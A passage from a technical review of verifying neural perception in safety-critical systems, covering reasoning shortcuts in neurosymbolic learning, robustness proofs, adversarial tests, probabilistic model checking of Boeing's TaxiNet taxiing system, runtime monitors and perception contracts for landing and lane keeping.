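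Evidence from real driving is less clear but supports the same conclusion. Marconato and colleagues used BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam scenes with 21 yes-or-no symbols, such as whether the road is clear, and four possible actions. DeepProbLog trained on actions alone scored 71 for actions and 39 for symbols. When it was also trained on symbol labels, it scored 68 and 61. A network trained only on symbol labels scored 60 for symbols, so perhaps a third of the shortfall from a perfect score came from missing labels and the rest from the ordinary difficulty of recognizing the symbols. Even with labels, the symbols for turning left were still predicted poorly, because annotators had marked the relevant ones as absent in many scenes.

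### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label symbols. If every combination of symbols occurs in the data and all of them have labels, the only perfect fit is the correct one. This also gives up the saving that made training on answers attractive. Labelling only some symbols is cheaper, but in the experiment with 16 pairs it did little by itself:

| Remedy | Digit score, DeepProbLog | Digit score, Semantic Loss | Digit score, Logic Tensor Networks |
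|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Some digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels, and a reward for using all symbols equally often | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Both of these, and a reward for symbols from which the image can be redrawn | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The combinations work well for two of the methods and poorly for the third, and Marconato and colleagues conclude that there is no general recipe. The reward for using symbols equally often also relies on the symbols being equally common, which is true of digits in a benchmark but not of pedestrians on a motorway.

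Another remedy is to train on several tasks that share the same symbols, so that a wrong assignment has to satisfy the logic of all of them. If the labels for two bits also state whether both are 1, the swap no longer fits, because it turns two zeros into two ones. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on sums and products of the same few digits, and its digit score was 0 after training on sums, 38 after products and 99.8 after both. The difficulty is finding the second task. To separate pedestrians from red lights, it has to be one in which they require different actions, like the ambulance's, and somebody has to collect examples of it.

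An engineer would like to know in advance which remedy a task needs. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat this as a constraint problem. The unknowns are the meanings of the network's outputs, and the training task supplies the constraints. The task is free of shortcuts if the problem has exactly one solution. For two-bit exclusive-or, their program finds one wrong solution, which swaps the meanings of 0 and 1.

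In another example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, each used once. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy this. Labelling the second output as 1 leaves two of them, and labelling the first as 0 leaves only the correct one, so two well-chosen labels can be enough. In general, telling the right assignment from k wrong ones takes at least log(k + 1)/log r labels, where r is the number of possible symbols, and at most one label for each output whose meaning is in doubt. These figures assume that an output means the same thing in every image, so a real network would need more.

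One test for shortcuts is to swap symbols two at a time and check whether the rule still holds. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task with no shortcuts always passes this test, but some tasks with shortcuts pass it too. For example, suppose three outputs must follow each other in the cycle 0, 1, 2, 0. Swapping any two symbols breaks the rule, but moving all three one step along the cycle does not. A full check is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case, and finding the smallest repair is NP-hard.

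On eight benchmark tasks, though, the check took about half a second or less. For BDD-OIA it found at least 10,000 wrong assignments, the most the program would count. The repair had to fix the meaning of all 21 outputs, which amounts to labelling everything. Takemura and colleagues used only a handful of artificial examples to describe the driving tasks, so the real data may allow fewer wrong assignments. They also report that no repair worked on a second driving task with 21 outputs, which is hard to understand because fixing all 21 should leave a single assignment.

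If the meaning remains ambiguous, the system could at least report the ambiguity. In the exclusive-or task with label 0, a network that cannot tell the two readings apart should give a probability of 0.5 each to "both bits are 0" and "both bits are 1". DeepProbLog cannot express this, because it treats the symbols as independent given the image. If each bit has a 0.5 chance of being 1, DeepProbLog also gives 0.25 to each of the unequal pairs, so the probability of the correct answer drops to 0.5. Training therefore pushes the network towards confidence in one reading, whether or not it is correct. Takemura and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by van Krieken and colleagues that identifies this independence assumption as the obstacle. Methods that keep several possible readings can avoid it. They do not recover the true meaning, but if an ambulance's network gave equal probability to "pedestrian"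 and "red light", that uncertainty would be a reason to stop.

The problem of wrong meanings is therefore limited to one style of training. A company that pays people to label pedestrians and trains its network on those labels still has the ordinary problem of an inaccurate network, but its "pedestrian" symbol doesn't systematically stand for something else. A defender of hybrid designs can accept the need for these labels, but the logic then saves less labelling than its advocates hoped, at least where the symbols matter for safety.

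### Proving that small changes do no harm

Even when a network has learned the right meanings, a very slight change to its input can change its output. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, used a network that was trained on labelled digits and was 98% accurate. They wanted to prove that changing each pixel value by no more than a small limit ε would never alter the answer that the network and the logic produce together.

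Suppose that, for all such changes, the network provably gives 3 a probability of at least 0.90 for the first image and 5 a probability of at least 0.85 for the second. The pair "3 and 5" then has a probability of at least 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. Other pairs that add up to 8 can only raise the total, so P(sum is 8) is at least 0.765. Since this is more than half, no other sum can be as likely, and the answer is 8 for all images within the limit.

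In general, each symbol's probability can lie anywhere in some interval, and the task is to find the lowest and highest probability the answer can have. The answer's probability is linear in each symbol's probability when the others are held fixed, so its extremes occur where every symbol's probability is at one end of its interval. With n symbols there are 2ⁿ such points, and in the worst case one has to check them all. Each check requires adding up the probabilities of all combinations of symbols that fit the answer, which is itself a hard counting problem. Manginas and colleagues show that the whole task is NP^#P-hard, roughly a hard search with a hard count at every step. Compiling the logic beforehand does the difficult part of the counting once, but the search remains NP-hard.

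They therefore settle for bounds that may be too wide but are never wrong. The method has four steps.

1. Compile the logic into a circuit that uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication.
2. Attach the circuit to the network's outputs, so that network and logic form one long calculation from pixels to answer.
3. Replace each pixel value by an interval, from ε below to ε above, and carry the intervals through the calculation. At every operation, compute an interval that contains all possible results.
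4. Compare the final intervals. If the right answer wins even in the worst case, the proof is complete. If not, the method has no result, and the answer may or may not be stable.

The intervals widen because the calculation does not track how quantities depend on each other. In the digit example, the first image's probability is at most 1 for the 3 and 0.10 for each other digit. The second image's is at most 1 for the 5 and 0.15 for each other digit. Nine pairs of digits add up to 8, and the calculation lets them all reach their maximum at once. This gives an upper bound of 1 + 8 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.12, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The lower bound of 0.765 happens to be exact here. In a deep network, the excess width accumulates from layer to layer.

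With ε = 0.001, the method proved the answer stable for 90.6% of test sums of two digits and 76.7% of sums of five. Computing the logic exactly, with the same approximation for the network, gave 90.6% and 78.3%, so approximating the logic lowered the results by at most 1.6 percentage points. Most of the decline from two digits to five comes from the number of images. If each image has about a 95% chance of passing, two both pass about 91% of the time and five all pass about 78% of the time.

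The speedup was large. With five or six digits and ε = 0.01, the exact treatment of the logic did not finish a single example in 72 hours. Marabou, an exact verifier for neural networks, took 314 seconds per image on the digit network alone.

Manginas and colleagues then moved to colour dashcam video at 240 by 320 pixels. One six-layer network detected red lights and cars in front with 97.2% accuracy. Another chose between accelerating and braking with 96.3% accuracy. The logic required braking for a red light or a car in front, and exactly one of the two actions at any time. The method took about a tenth of a second per image.

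| Largest change to a pixel (ε) | Test images with a proof of stability |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

These changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004. The method proved zero per cent of cases at a quarter of a step, so its proofs currently cover only smaller changes, which a camera would round away. It failed at that size because the intervals had become too wide to rule out an error, and the system may still withstand such changes. Manginas and colleagues expect that tighter bounds, and networks trained to be easy to verify, would allow proofs for much larger changes.

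### When logic helps against attacks

Testing can cover larger changes to the image than proof can. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) attacked systems written in Scallop. This language is in the same family as DeepProbLog and saves time by considering only the k most probable derivations of each answer. For each task, the researchers compared a network followed by logic with a similar network followed by more learned layers. The attacker knew the whole system, including the logic, and searched for small changes to the input that would produce a wrong answer. For digits, each pixel could change by up to 0.03, about eight brightness steps.

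The table shows each system's accuracy without an attack and the share of that accuracy lost under attack. Ranges cover different values of k. The permitted changes differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Accuracy, learned layers | Accuracy, logic | Lost to attack, learned layers | Lost to attack, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three digits | 98% | 98% | 18% | 7% |
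| Number of 3s and 4s among five digits | 98% | 98–99% | 31% | 7–9% |
| Type of leaf | 86% | 81–85% | 60% | 68–79% |
| Connected path in a drawing (Pathfinder) | 73% | 73% | 71% | 97–99% |
| Spoken word | 86% | 85–88% | 66% | 81–87% |

Logic helped with adding and counting, and it helped even more with the sum of five digits. On that task, the attack removed 99% of the learned layers' accuracy but only 10–11% of the accuracy of the system with logic. This comparison overstates the benefit of logic, because the learned layers were right only 28% of the time before the attack. The counting task gives a fairer comparison, since both systems started out about equally accurate.

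This is probably because the rules of arithmetic are exact. Learned layers have to approximate addition from examples, so an attacker can exploit errors in the approximation as well as in reading the digits, whereas with logic only the reading can be attacked. For leaves, the logic was a table of shapes, margins and textures, and for speech it was a list of the sounds in each word. Neither saves the network much difficult work, and both may give the attacker more intermediate symbols to corrupt. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects, logic lowered accuracy by about six percentage points, and attacks removed nearly all accuracy both with and without it.

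Both failures occurred in the Pathfinder task. The network was supposed to mark dots and the links between them so that the logic could work out whether a path existed. When Richards and colleagues plotted the symbols, they found that the network was switching a single dot on or off in the same region of every image. It had learned to answer the question by itself and pass the result through the logic encoded as a dot. Accuracy did not reveal this, since it matched that of the purely neural system, but under attack the system lost nearly all of its accuracy. One task cannot establish that shortcuts cause fragility in general, but it does show that readable symbols are useful, because a person who looked at the plots could see that something was wrong.

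A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a proof, since a better attack might have succeeded. Richards and colleagues measured resistance to particular attacks at a realistic size, whereas Manginas and colleagues proved resistance to all changes below a very small size.

### Stable and wrong

Neither result shows that the symbols are true. For the driving networks, the verified property was that the detector and the action selector agree with the rule. Its probability is

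P(rule satisfied) = (1 − P(car in front)) · (1 − P(red light)) · P(accelerate) + P(brake).

Suppose the light is red and both networks miss it. The detector gives 0.02 for a red light and 0.01 for a car in front, and the selector gives 0.98 for accelerating and 0.02 for braking. The formula gives 0.97. Manginas and colleagues count an image as safe if this number stays above 0.5 for all permitted changes. The image could pass that test while the car accelerates through the red light, because the formula does not include the actual state of the light. Both networks look at the same image, so whatever hides the light from one may well hide it from the other.

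The digit experiment is better in this respect because its bounds are on the probability of the correct sum, which is known from the test images' labels. A car on the road has no label for the current frame, so a check that runs during driving can establish that the network would give the same answer for slightly different pixels, but not that the answer is right.

A network can also be accurate without being provably robust. The dashcam networks were right about 97% of the time, but at ε = 0.001 the method could not prove stability for a single image. Robustness only compares the network's outputs for similar images with each other, so it doesn't measure whether those outputs are correct.

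A proof of robustness gives some information about P(E), the chance of a perception error beyond tolerance. When a tester has confirmed that the network reads one image correctly, the proof extends that result to every image within ε of it. But two consecutive frames from a moving camera differ in many pixels by far more than ε, which is a quarter of a brightness step, so the proof for one frame doesn't cover the next.

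## Steering an aircraft on a taxiway: building a model of the network's errors

A proof about one image does not show how often a network errs in use, or how those errors affect a vehicle that keeps moving and taking new images. Researchers have tried to calculate both for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway, and a neural network called TaxiNet uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between its heading and the centreline in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to choose whether to go straight, turn left or turn right, and then the camera takes the next image.

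Boeing set two safety requirements. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline, because beyond that it is off the taxiway. It must also never point more than 35° away from the centreline, because it would then be hard to manoeuvre.

Nobody can directly prove that the whole system meets these requirements, for the same reasons as in the street example. There is no mathematical description of which images the camera could take from a given position, and verification tools handle only networks of modest size, whereas TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Fulton and colleagues add that these tools ignore the order in which images arrive, although a misreading may be harmless in one image but harmful if it repeats for several seconds.

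### A table in place of the camera

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues avoid these problems by replacing the camera and the network in the proof with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true position. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray had already built a similar model from a classifier's error counts in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021).

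To keep the table small, Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the distance from the centreline into five cells, each 3.2 m wide, and the heading into three cells, each about 23° wide. Boeing supplied 11,108 images with known true positions. The researchers ran them through the network and counted the results. For the heading, they found:

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
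|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Developers routinely produce such counts, called a confusion matrix, when they test a classifier. TaxiNet's results for distance were also uneven. The network chose the right cell for 84% of images taken near the centreline, but for only 25% of those from the far left and 36% of those from the far right, where there is least room for a mistake. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the good result at the centre to training images taken mostly along the centreline.

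The table, the controller's rules and a simple model of the aircraft's movement form a Markov chain, a system in which the current state determines the probability of each possible next state. A program called a model checker can add up the probabilities of all paths that lead to a forbidden state.

One such path is short enough to calculate by hand. The aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. The table and the controller's rules give a 61% chance of the correct command, which is to go straight, and a 26.6% chance of a right turn, mainly because the network often reads a straight heading as a left one. In the model, this turn takes the aircraft to the right of the line, heading right. A second right turn, which has a 3.7% chance, would then exceed the heading limit. The chance of exceeding the limit this way within two decisions is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%.

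The model checker, PRISM, did this for every path over 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. The size of the network does not affect the calculation, because the table's size depends only on the number of cells.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that rejects suspicious images. In a separate set of 5,554 images, they looked for patterns in the network's internal values that accompanied errors of more than 1 m or 5°. If a new image produces one of these patterns, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system switches to a safe state, for instance by stopping. The guard rejected 17.9% of Boeing's images. Heading accuracy was 76% on the rest, up from 70% without the guard. The probability of the path above falls from about 1% to about 0.4%.

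### Three wrong readings in a row

Multiplying 0.266 by 0.037 is correct only if the second error is independent of the first, given the aircraft's position. PRISM multiplies this way at every step. Păsăreanu and colleagues state the assumptions behind this: the images are independent samples from a distribution that doesn't change over time, and the test images come from the same distribution.

The risk of leaving the taxiway depends heavily on whether the network's errors are independent. Suppose an aircraft leaves the taxiway after three wrong readings in a row, and 5% of readings are wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that a given set of three readings is all wrong is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. Now suppose all the errors come from low sun shining into the lens, which spoils either all three images or none. The first reading is still wrong 5% of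 the time, but the other two are then certain to be wrong as well, so the probability is 0.05, which is 400 times as high. If each wrong reading instead has an even chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, which is 100 times as high as with independent errors.

The error table is the same in all these cases, because 5% of readings are wrong in each. Testing the network on more separate images would only confirm the 5% error rate. Engineers need images in their original sequence to find out whether the errors occur close together.

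Assuming independence can also make the result too pessimistic. On a route with 1,000 readings, independent errors at a rate of 5% give about an 11% chance of three in a row. If glare instead spoils every reading on one route in twenty and none on the others, the aircraft leaves the taxiway on only 5% of routes. With ten readings per route, the chance with independent errors drops to about 0.1%, while the chance with glare is still 5%. Whether assuming independence overstates or understates the risk therefore depends on how long the disturbance lasts compared with the route.

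The model relies even more heavily on independence when the guard makes repeated attempts. Ten independent rejections in a row have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. If the cause of a rejection persists through all ten images, the probability of ten rejections could be close to 0.179. The aircraft would then stop far more often than the model predicts, which would be inconvenient but not dangerous if stopping is safe. The model also assumes the aircraft stays still while the camera takes another image, whereas a real aircraft keeps rolling.

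### Separate tables for bright and dark images

A shared cause of errors distorts the calculation less if engineers can identify it and measure the network's performance with and without it. Watson, Alur and colleagues did this for lighting in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025). They divided Boeing's images into a bright set and a dark set and made a table for each. The network read the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones.

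Both errors in the path calculated above are much more common in the dark. When the aircraft was on the centreline and heading straight, the network read 964 bright images correctly and 44 as "on the line, heading left". For dark images, the counts were 499 and 621. When the aircraft was on the line but heading right, the network read the heading as left for one bright image and 23 dark ones. An aircraft that suffers the first error is therefore probably in the dark, where the second is also more likely.

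In Watson and colleagues' method, a scenario is a stretch of 20 steps in one kind of light. For each possible starting state, they calculate the probability b of an error during the scenario, and the probabilities A of ending it in each of the safe states. An error means either leaving the taxiway or exceeding the heading limit. For two scenarios in sequence, the error probabilities are

b = b₁ + A₁b₂.

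The aircraft either fails in the first scenario, or survives it and fails in the second from wherever the first one left it. The researchers have to calculate A and b only once for each kind of light, and can then combine them in any order. The results for two scenarios in a row, 40 steps in all, were:

| Light | Starting on the line, heading straight | Starting at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
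| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| One table for all images | 0.307 | 0.399 |

(These are worst cases. The aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting as described, and the calculation puts the rest of the probability wherever it does most harm.)

Using a single table amounts to assuming that the light changes at random from one image to the next, which daylight doesn't do. Under that assumption, the probability of an error is about 31%. The accuracy figures imply that about 43% of Boeing's images were bright. If the same share of runs took place entirely in bright light and the rest entirely in the dark, the average risk would be at most about 33%. The single table gets the average nearly right because this network errs so often that failures are common either way. But it doesn't show that an aircraft starting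 on the line has a risk of at most 3% in steady bright light and up to 55% in the dark. If the network were much more accurate, so that only several rare errors in a row could cause a failure, the average could also be badly wrong, as in the glare example.

Often nobody knows in advance how the light will change. For this, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position with two properties. If the condition holds at the start of a scenario, the probability of an error is at most ε in any light, and if the aircraft survives, the condition still holds at the end. After k scenarios in any order, the probability of an error is then at most

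1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For bright light alone, they could prove this with ε = 0.01, which puts the chance of failure over ten scenarios at 9.6% at most. For any mixture of bright and dark, their bound has ε = 0.306, which allows an 84% chance of failure over five scenarios. The rule is sound, but it can overstate the risk.

The same method works for conditions other than light. Watson and colleagues applied it to a simulated model race car with lidar, where the conditions were the shapes of track segments. The highest probability of failure was 0.338 for four left turns in a row and 0.069 for four right turns, so a designer might accept the car for clockwise tracks only. Light was the only weather condition they analysed for the aircraft, but adding rain or fog would require just another set of images and another table.

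This accounts for dependence between errors only as far as the chosen conditions explain it. Watson and colleagues assume that the light and the aircraft's cell fully determine the probabilities of the readings, so within the bright scenario, errors are again independent from one image to the next. A dirty lens could spoil every image of a run, but without a separate table for dirty lenses, the calculation treats these errors as independent. The engineers could add a table for each cause they know of, but not for causes nobody has thought of.

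### Requirements for any sequence of readings

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives which readings would keep the aircraft safe, whatever network produces them. The derivation uses no images or probabilities, and it avoids the question of how errors are distributed.

1. Check that the controller keeps the aircraft safe when every reading is correct. If it doesn't, the fault lies outside perception.
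2. Allow the readings to take any value, and find all sequences of positions and readings that end in an error.
3. Work backwards from each error to the last reading that could have prevented it, and forbid the readings that make the error unavoidable.

The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, meaning one no stricter than necessary. A network keeps the aircraft safe in the model if and only if it stays within these sequences.

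In a coarse version with three cells for distance and three for heading, suppose the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and heading right, so it must turn left now. Three of the nine readings produce that command: "right of the line, heading right", "right of the line, heading straight" and "near the line, heading right". Any of the three is acceptable, although two are wrong. At the error rates Păsăreanu and colleagues measured on Boeing's images, the network gives the correct reading in this position about 31% of the time and an acceptable one about 74%.

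This partly answers the sceptic's complaint that nobody can write a specification for a perception network. The requirement relates the network's output to the aircraft's true position and doesn't mention pixels. A perception contract similarly lists the allowed outputs for each true state. Engineers can test the network against the requirement on labelled images, and Boeing is using such conditions to help work out what the network must do. But testing only samples the network's behaviour, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove formally that a network meets the requirement.

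They therefore propose to enforce it while the aircraft is moving. The aircraft's true position is unknown then, so they derive a stricter requirement that refers only to the sequence of readings. A monitor follows this sequence and aborts the run as soon as a reading breaks the requirement. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes the lack of ground truth during operation as a difficulty for perception in general.

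The monitor can detect a dangerous reading without being given the aircraft's position, because it can work out the position from the commands alone, by dead reckoning. The aircraft starts in a known position, each reading leads to one command, and each command moves the aircraft to exactly one new position. The monitor stops any command that would lead to an error from the current position. In the coarse version it has seven states, which match the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach in the model. The method remains practical with finer cells. For 303 possible readings, the monitor had 301 states, and the computer derived it in 82 seconds.

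The monitor's guarantee holds even when the network's errors are dependent, because it covers every sequence of readings, including three hundred wrong ones in a row caused by the same glare. But the guarantee requires an accurate starting position and an accurate model of movement. If a wet surface or a gust carries a real aircraft further to the right than the model predicts, the calculated position is wrong from then on, and the monitor cannot correct it even if the network reads the new position perfectly.

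It also stops the aircraft often. In the position described above, the network gives an unacceptable reading about 26% of the time. Using the measured error rates, Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of an abort approaches one as the route gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. This calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but here, if the assumption is wrong, only the predicted number of stops is affected.

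### Error rates with a margin

The probabilities so far are estimated from a finite set of images, so they could be too low. For example, if the aircraft is at the far left of the taxiway and heading straight, a reading of "right of the line, heading straight" would make it turn left and leave the taxiway at once. TaxiNet's table shows that the network placed none of the 398 far-left images to the right of the line, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. By the 3/n rule, though, 398 images without the error only show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below about 0.75%.

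Because percentages from a sample can be off, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the final result. The computation was so heavy that they could not get beyond four steps in two hours, even after leaving out errors that never occurred in the data. In the one case where they could include those errors, the result hardly changed.

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) build the uncertainty into the table. They call a model of a system conservative if the lowest probability of safety it allows is no higher than the true one, so an engineer can rely on that figure as a lower bound. A table of plain percentages gives no such assurance, because each percentage comes from a limited sample and is an average over a whole cell. TaxiNet's far-left cell, for instance, covers positions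 from 4.8 m to 8 m from the line, and the network may do much worse at one end than at the other.

Cleaveland and colleagues replace each percentage with an interval. They start with a confidence interval for the average error rate in the cell. To be 95% confident that all the intervals are correct, they divide the allowed 5% chance of error among the cells, so with 20 cells each interval needs a confidence of 99.75%. Then they fit a smooth curve to the whole data set, use it to estimate how much the error rate changes across the cell, and widen the interval by that amount at both ends. The model checker uses the least favourable values in the intervals. Small cells contain few images and so have wide confidence intervals, while large cells need more widening, so engineers have to choose a cell size that balances the two.

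They prove that the resulting figure for the whole system is conservative with the chosen confidence. The proof assumes that the extra widening covers the variation within each cell, which they say was largely true in their experiments. It also requires a conservative model of the controller and the vehicle's movement.

Their test case was a simulated car that had to brake for a stationary car ahead. They collected 181,000 readings from an object detector, YOLO11, over 500 slow approaches, and built models from them. Then they let the system brake by itself 500 times, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s. It crashed 330 times, so the true crash rate was probably between 62% and 70%. The range from the conservative model included the true rate for every cell size they tried. A model with plain percentages never included it, and intervals without the extra widening included it only for small cells.

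This is better evidence than the aircraft studies offer, because it compares the model's prediction with what the vehicle then did. The prediction was right even though successive images of the same approach are presumably not independent. The wide confidence intervals may have helped, but the method has no specific protection against errors that occur together. The formula for the intervals treats the 181,000 readings as independent trials, although each approach supplied 362 of them on average. In the glare example, an interval from 3% to 8% around the error rate of 5% would raise the highest probability of three wrong readings from 0.000125 to 0.08³, or about 0.0005. The true probability with glare is 0.05, and to cover it the interval would have to include 100%, the error rate just after another error.

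### What the images represent

The probabilities calculated for the aircraft are correct if the error table, the controller's rules and the movement model are correct. The movement model is crude. It ignores speed, and one command shifts the aircraft sideways by a whole cell. It also counts steps instead of seconds, so its probabilities are not directly comparable with aviation's limit, which applies per flight hour. Watson and colleagues say their own figures "should be taken with a grain of salt" and are more useful for showing trends. Păsăreanu and colleagues left checking their models in hardware simulations to future work.

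The error table applies to conditions like those in Boeing's images. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that these images are representative of what the camera will record, and the calculation cannot test that assumption. Watson and colleagues showed how much it matters by dividing the images. More than half were dark, so a single table describes an aircraft that spends more than half its time in the dark. With the same network and proof, an airline that taxied only in daylight would have a much lower risk, and one that taxied mostly at dusk would have a higher one. A check for distribution shift could warn the crew that current images differ from the test set, but it would not provide the correct error rates for them.

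In Watson and colleagues' method, a "domain expert" lists the conditions that matter and provides images for each. The final probability is only as reliable as this person's judgement that the list is complete and the images are typical, so a regulator would have to examine both the list and the images. The expert can at least say which airports, hours and seasons the images cover, and somebody else can check that.

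The amount of data is a harder problem. By the 3/n rule, it would take about three million images from the edge of the taxiway to show that a dangerous misreading there happens less than once in a million images. Boeing's set has 398 from the far left. The images would also have to be independent. Three million frames from an aircraft standing at the edge, which would take a little over a day to record at 30 frames per second, would not qualify because nearly all of them would show the same stretch of taxiway in the same weather.

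## Lane keeping and landing by camera: bounds on perception error

Even if engineers don't know how often a network errs, they may be able to determine how large its errors can be before the vehicle is in danger. The planner in the street example, for instance, can tolerate overestimates of up to 5 m. As with the taxiway monitor, the proof covers every sequence of readings within the limit, so the errors need not be independent. Engineers still have to test whether the network's errors stay within the limit.

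A perception contract generalises this margin. Most of the work on such contracts comes from Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

### Conformance and correctness

Write x for the true state of the vehicle and e for the conditions around it, such as light and weather. The perception module then outputs h(x, e). A contract M assigns to every state x a set M(x) of allowed outputs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it, for a given region of states and a given range of conditions:

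- Conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x) for every state x in the region and all conditions e in the range.
- Correctness: if perception could output anything in M(x) whenever the true state is x, the vehicle would still never leave the safe set.

In the street example, M(x) contains every distance up to x + 5 m. For a pedestrian 30 m away, the network may output 20 m or 35 m, but not 36 m.

The contract must be loose enough for the network to conform to it and tight enough for the controller to be safe under it. Any network conforms to a contract that allows every output, but no controller is safe under it. If the contract allows only the true value, the system is as safe as the controller is with perfect perception, but no real network conforms. There may be no contract in between that meets both requirements.

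The safety proof goes step by step. The vehicle starts in a state that the contract covers, so by conformance its first reading is in M(x). The next state is therefore among those the correctness calculation has already considered, all of which are safe. If the contract covers them too, the same argument applies to the next reading, and so on. The contract has to cover every state the vehicle can reach, but nobody knows those states before the proof. In practice, engineers start with a region that is much too large, and the calculation then shows that the vehicle stays in a small part of it.

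Software can check correctness because it involves only the controller and the equations of motion. Researchers can only test conformance, which involves the network and the images, on data with known true states.

### Keeping a car in its lane

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) built sets of this kind for a simulated electric car on a straight road. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each camera image. Other software uses the markings to calculate the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane, and the controller steers the car back towards the centre. The car is unsafe if it is more than 2 m from the centre.

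The researchers divided the car's possible positions and angles into as many as 160 cells and did the following for each cell:

1. Run the perception software on at least 300 images with known true states, and fit a linear formula that predicts its average output from the truth. This captures systematic errors, such as a tendency to read too far to the left.
2. From the controller's rules and the equations of motion, find the output nearest to this average that would make the car's tracking error grow in the next step. The tracking error combines distance and angle in one number.
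3. Allow every output that is nearer than that.

They then used CBMC, a verification tool for C programs, to confirm that the controller's code never lets the tracking error grow if it receives only allowed outputs.

These sets are safe by construction, so the open question is how many real outputs fall inside them. At the smallest cell size, more than 90% did in several cells, but very few did in a band of cells through the lane centre. A car well to the left of the centre has to steer right, and many wrong readings still produce a suitable turn. A car on the centreline and pointing straight ahead should not turn, so almost any misreading increases its tracking error, and the allowed set shrinks nearly to a point. The same happens when the car is off to one side but already heading back at exactly the controller's target angle.

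Hsieh and colleagues consider the failure at the centre harmless because the car is then as far as possible from both edges of the lane. That is plausible, but they have not proved it. The controller steers towards the cells in this band, so a real car would spend much of its time where the proof does not apply. A requirement that let the car wander slightly around the centre might allow the proof to cover these cells.

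More outputs fell inside the sets when the researchers tested only on two-lane roads than when they also included roads with four and six lanes. They found the same pattern, including the band, for a robot that drives between rows of corn. They warn against reading a 90% match as a 90% probability of safety, because they sampled positions and conditions uniformly, and these are not uniformly distributed in real driving.

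### Landing into the sun

Hsieh and colleagues derived the size of each set from safety and then measured how well the network fitted it. Li and colleagues reverse the order. Their algorithm fits the set to the network's outputs and then looks for conditions in which that set is safe:

1. Sample states and conditions, run the perception software, and fit two formulas. One predicts the average output for each state. The other gives a radius around this average that contains a chosen share of the outputs, for example 91%.
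2. Calculate every state that the vehicle could reach if perception could output anything within that radius.
3. If all of these states are safe, stop. If only some are, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, remove the light or weather conditions in which the readings were furthest from the truth, and start again. If at some moment none of the reachable states is safe, report a counterexample.

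If the algorithm succeeds, its result includes a list of the conditions under which the proof holds. Engineers can therefore calculate an operating domain instead of declaring one from experience, as they usually have to.

Hoeffding's inequality determines the number of samples. With n samples, the true share of outputs inside the contract is at least the measured share minus √(ln(1/δ)/2n), except with probability δ. Keeping this gap to one percentage point with δ = 0.1% requires about 34,500 samples. The inequality strictly applies only to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, whereas the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. The difference is probably small with so many samples and such simple formulas.

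Li and colleagues applied the algorithm to a prototype system for landing aircraft at airports without expensive radio guidance. A neural network finds key points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to work out the aircraft's position and orientation. The approach begins 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m, and the aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. The aircraft and images were simulated, but the vision software was real.

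Their other test was a drone flying through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulation of their laboratory. Its vision software is a particle filter, which keeps many guesses of the drone's position and gives more weight to those that match the camera image.

| | Landing | Drone race |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | ambient light, angle of the sun | ambient light, fog |
| Share of readings required inside the contract | 90% | 70% |
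| Share measured on the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Share measured during simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in the accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
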